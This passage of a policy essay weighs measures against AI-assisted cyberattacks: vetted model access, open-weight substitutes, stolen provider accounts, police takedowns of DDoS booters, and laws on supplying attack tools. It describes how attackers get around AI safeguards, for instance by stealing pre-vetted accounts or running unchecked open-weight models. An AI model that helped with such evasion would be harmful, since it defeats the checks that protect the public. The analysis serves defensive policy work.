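Vetted access can avoid this problem by giving a model with fewer restrictions to people who can show who they are and why they need the help. If vetted professionals had caused 9,000 of the false alarms in the example, about half of the remaining flags would be correct, and the company could be stricter with everyone else.

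OpenAI began a programme of this kind, Trusted Access for Cyber, in February 2026. Anthropic was more restrictive with Claude Mythos Preview in April, giving it to about a dozen partners and more than 40 other organisations that maintain important software.

Vetting can disadvantage smaller defenders. A large bank can easily prove its identity and purpose, but the one-person firm that looks after the dental supplier's computers may never apply. The organisations that most need cheap help could then have access only to the more restricted model.

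### Open-weight models and stolen accounts

An attacker who uses an open-weight model does not need to get past these checks. That may be one reason DeepSeek's models were common on the attackers' ARTEX systems the FBI examined, but the models are also cheap. The finding therefore does not show how many of these attackers would have used Claude or GPT if those models had no safeguards.

An attacker can also pay a hosting company to run an open-weight model, as many people do because large models need expensive hardware. The company could look for misuse and close accounts, as OpenAI does, but it has less reason to if customers can take the same model to a competitor that doesn't check.

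Attackers can also use other people's accounts, as in the thefts Amazon reported in November. Greig (2026), in *FBI flash alert says Artex tool automating cyberattacks at ‘machine speed’*, adds that Amazon linked the thieves to China and called the operation "self-sustaining" because they used the stolen accounts to pay for the search for more accounts.

Banning a stolen account punishes the customer who lost it, and the attacker moves on to another. Vetting doesn't stop an attacker who steals an account that has already passed. A vetted account would be more useful to the attacker because it has fewer restrictions.

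Defenders can still shrink attackers' supply of stolen accounts by helping owners notice the theft sooner. Suppose each stolen account leads to one more for every five days of use. If owners take ten days to notice, each account yields two others and the supply grows. If they notice within four days, each yields at most 0.8 on average and the supply shrinks. Spending limits and alerts about unusual use would therefore help more than defenders might expect from their modest cost, though attackers could still buy accounts from traders like the one Trellix found.

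### How much time safeguards buy

In *Cybersecurity and the Gap Between Skill and Ability*, Schneier argues that safeguards will not work in the long term because people will pass open-weight models around as script kiddies once passed around tools. He says that having models report malicious requests to the authorities might gain "a few months at best", since a model run on someone's own computer will not send reports. He also argues that making models unable to attack would make them worse at defence, because finding a vulnerability takes the same knowledge whether the aim is to fix it or exploit it.

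AISI's estimate that open-weight models are four to seven months behind fits Schneier's idea of a short delay. Even a few months can be valuable, because organisations in Verizon's data took a median of 43 days to install a patch. If a restricted model found a vulnerability, many could fix it before attackers had an equally good model. The delay would be little help to a factory that replaces its computers every fifteen years.

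Safeguards may also continue to deter casual users after a good open-weight model comes out. Hughes and colleagues reported that members of criminal forums complained about the safeguards and found the alternatives poor. Many people who are curious about hacking will presumably give up if their usual chatbot refuses and the alternative takes a weekend to set up.

These views are compatible if they concern different people. Safeguards delay people willing to set up another model by months, and probably delay those who are unwilling for longer. Easy-to-use frameworks threaten the second delay most, because they reduce the work of using a substitute. The forum evidence is from before ARTEX had spread, so that delay may already be shorter.

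### Police action against sellers

Many attackers live in countries that will not extradite them, so the FBI's *Cyber Strategy* targets their servers, money and tools as well as seeking arrests. According to the strategy, dismantling a tool forces criminals to rebuild their methods. This is plausible for a tool that one group controls, but much less so for one with thousands of independent copies.

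The best measurements of police action concern "booters", websites that sell distributed denial-of-service (DDoS) attacks. These attacks flood a website or home connection with so much traffic that it stops working. Booters are a good comparison because they are built for novices, although DDoS attacks are not intrusions. The customer pays a few tens of dollars a month and enters a target.

*Booting the Booters* (Collier, Thomas and colleagues, 2019) compared five years of attack records with the dates of police actions, allowing for trends and seasonal patterns. *Assessing the Aftermath* (Vu, Collier and colleagues, 2025) did the same for two later waves of website seizures.

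| Action | What happened to the number of attacks |
|---|---|
| Well-publicised court cases | No consistent change |
| Closing a single booter | A significant but short fall |
| Hack Forums closes its booter market, 2016 | Lower for 13 weeks |
| FBI seizes 15 websites and prosecutors charge three people, December 2018 | About a third lower for at least 10 weeks |
| Police seize about 50 websites, December 2022 | 20 to 40% lower, for six weeks at most |
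| Police seize 13 more, May 2023 | Little change |

Broad actions against booters worked better than narrow ones, but their effects wore off. The second of the two recent waves had much less effect than the first. More than half of the booters from the first wave returned, typically within a day, and all of those from the second did, typically within two days. However, many customers did not follow them to their new websites, which attracted 80 to 90% fewer visitors, and some operators left the business.

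Hack Forums closed its market without a police order, and the effect lasted longer than that of the seizure of some 50 websites. The forum had been where sellers and beginners met. AI companies and code-sharing sites may have similar power over attack tools, at least while most users go through them.

A cheaper measure was also promising. From December 2017 to June 2018, Britain's National Crime Agency bought search adverts telling young people who looked for booters that using them was illegal. Attacks on British targets stopped growing in those months, while attacks on American targets kept rising. The comparison covers only two countries, so something else may have caused the difference. But the adverts reached people before they became customers, and many novices may not know they are about to commit a crime.

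Police have continued to close booters, including 27 in December 2024. The same approach should work fairly well on sellers of criminal chatbots, who also need a website, a brand and a way to take payments. It is poorly suited to ARTEX, because each user runs a separate copy, leaving no central service to seize.

### Laws against making and supplying attack tools

Prosecutors can also charge a person who supplies a tool that somebody else uses. Article 6 of the Budapest Convention, the main international treaty on computer crime, requires countries to outlaw making, selling or distributing programs designed or adapted "primarily" for certain computer crimes. The person must act intentionally and without right, and must intend that someone use the program for such a crime. The article exempts authorised testing and the protection of computer systems. Countries may opt out of parts of it, but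 not the ban on distributing stolen passwords.

The word "primarily" was a compromise. According to the treaty's official commentary, the drafters considered covering only programs made exclusively for crime, but decided that this would be almost impossible to prove, since nearly any attack tool has some lawful use. They also rejected a rule covering every program a criminal might use, which would have threatened ordinary security work.

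Britain's version, section 3A of the Computer Misuse Act, has been in force since 2008 and carries up to two years in prison. It covers anyone who makes, adapts or supplies a program intending it to be used for an intrusion or a similar crime. It also covers anyone who supplies or offers one believing that such use is "likely". Under their guidance, prosecutors should consider whether the developer made the program only for crime, whether it is sold openly through legitimate channels, and how widely people use it lawfully.

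The law works best when a seller's own words or customers reveal what a tool is for. In 2018 a British court gave a two-year prison sentence to a man who sold programs for hiding malware from antivirus software. The same year, an American court gave a 33-month sentence to the author of NanoCore, a program for controlling computers remotely. He had presented it as a legitimate tool but sold it on a hacking forum, and he admitted knowing that some buyers would use it for crime.

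ARTEX would be a much harder case. Autumn gave it away, told people not to use it on live systems and withdrew it after the attacks. China has not joined the Budapest Convention, but its criminal law also covers people who supply tools made specially for intrusions, or any tool to someone they know is using it for one. A prosecutor would have to show that ARTEX, a penetration-testing framework, was made specially for crime, or that Autumn knew what particular users were doing.

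Anyone still distributing ARTEX in Britain may be in a weaker position than Autumn was in July, because the FBI's warning makes it harder to deny knowing about the attacks. But it's unclear what "likely" means when thousands of people download the same program and an unknown share of them are researchers. The seller of APEX AI, who advertises complete plans for ransomware attacks, would find it much harder to claim a lawful purpose.
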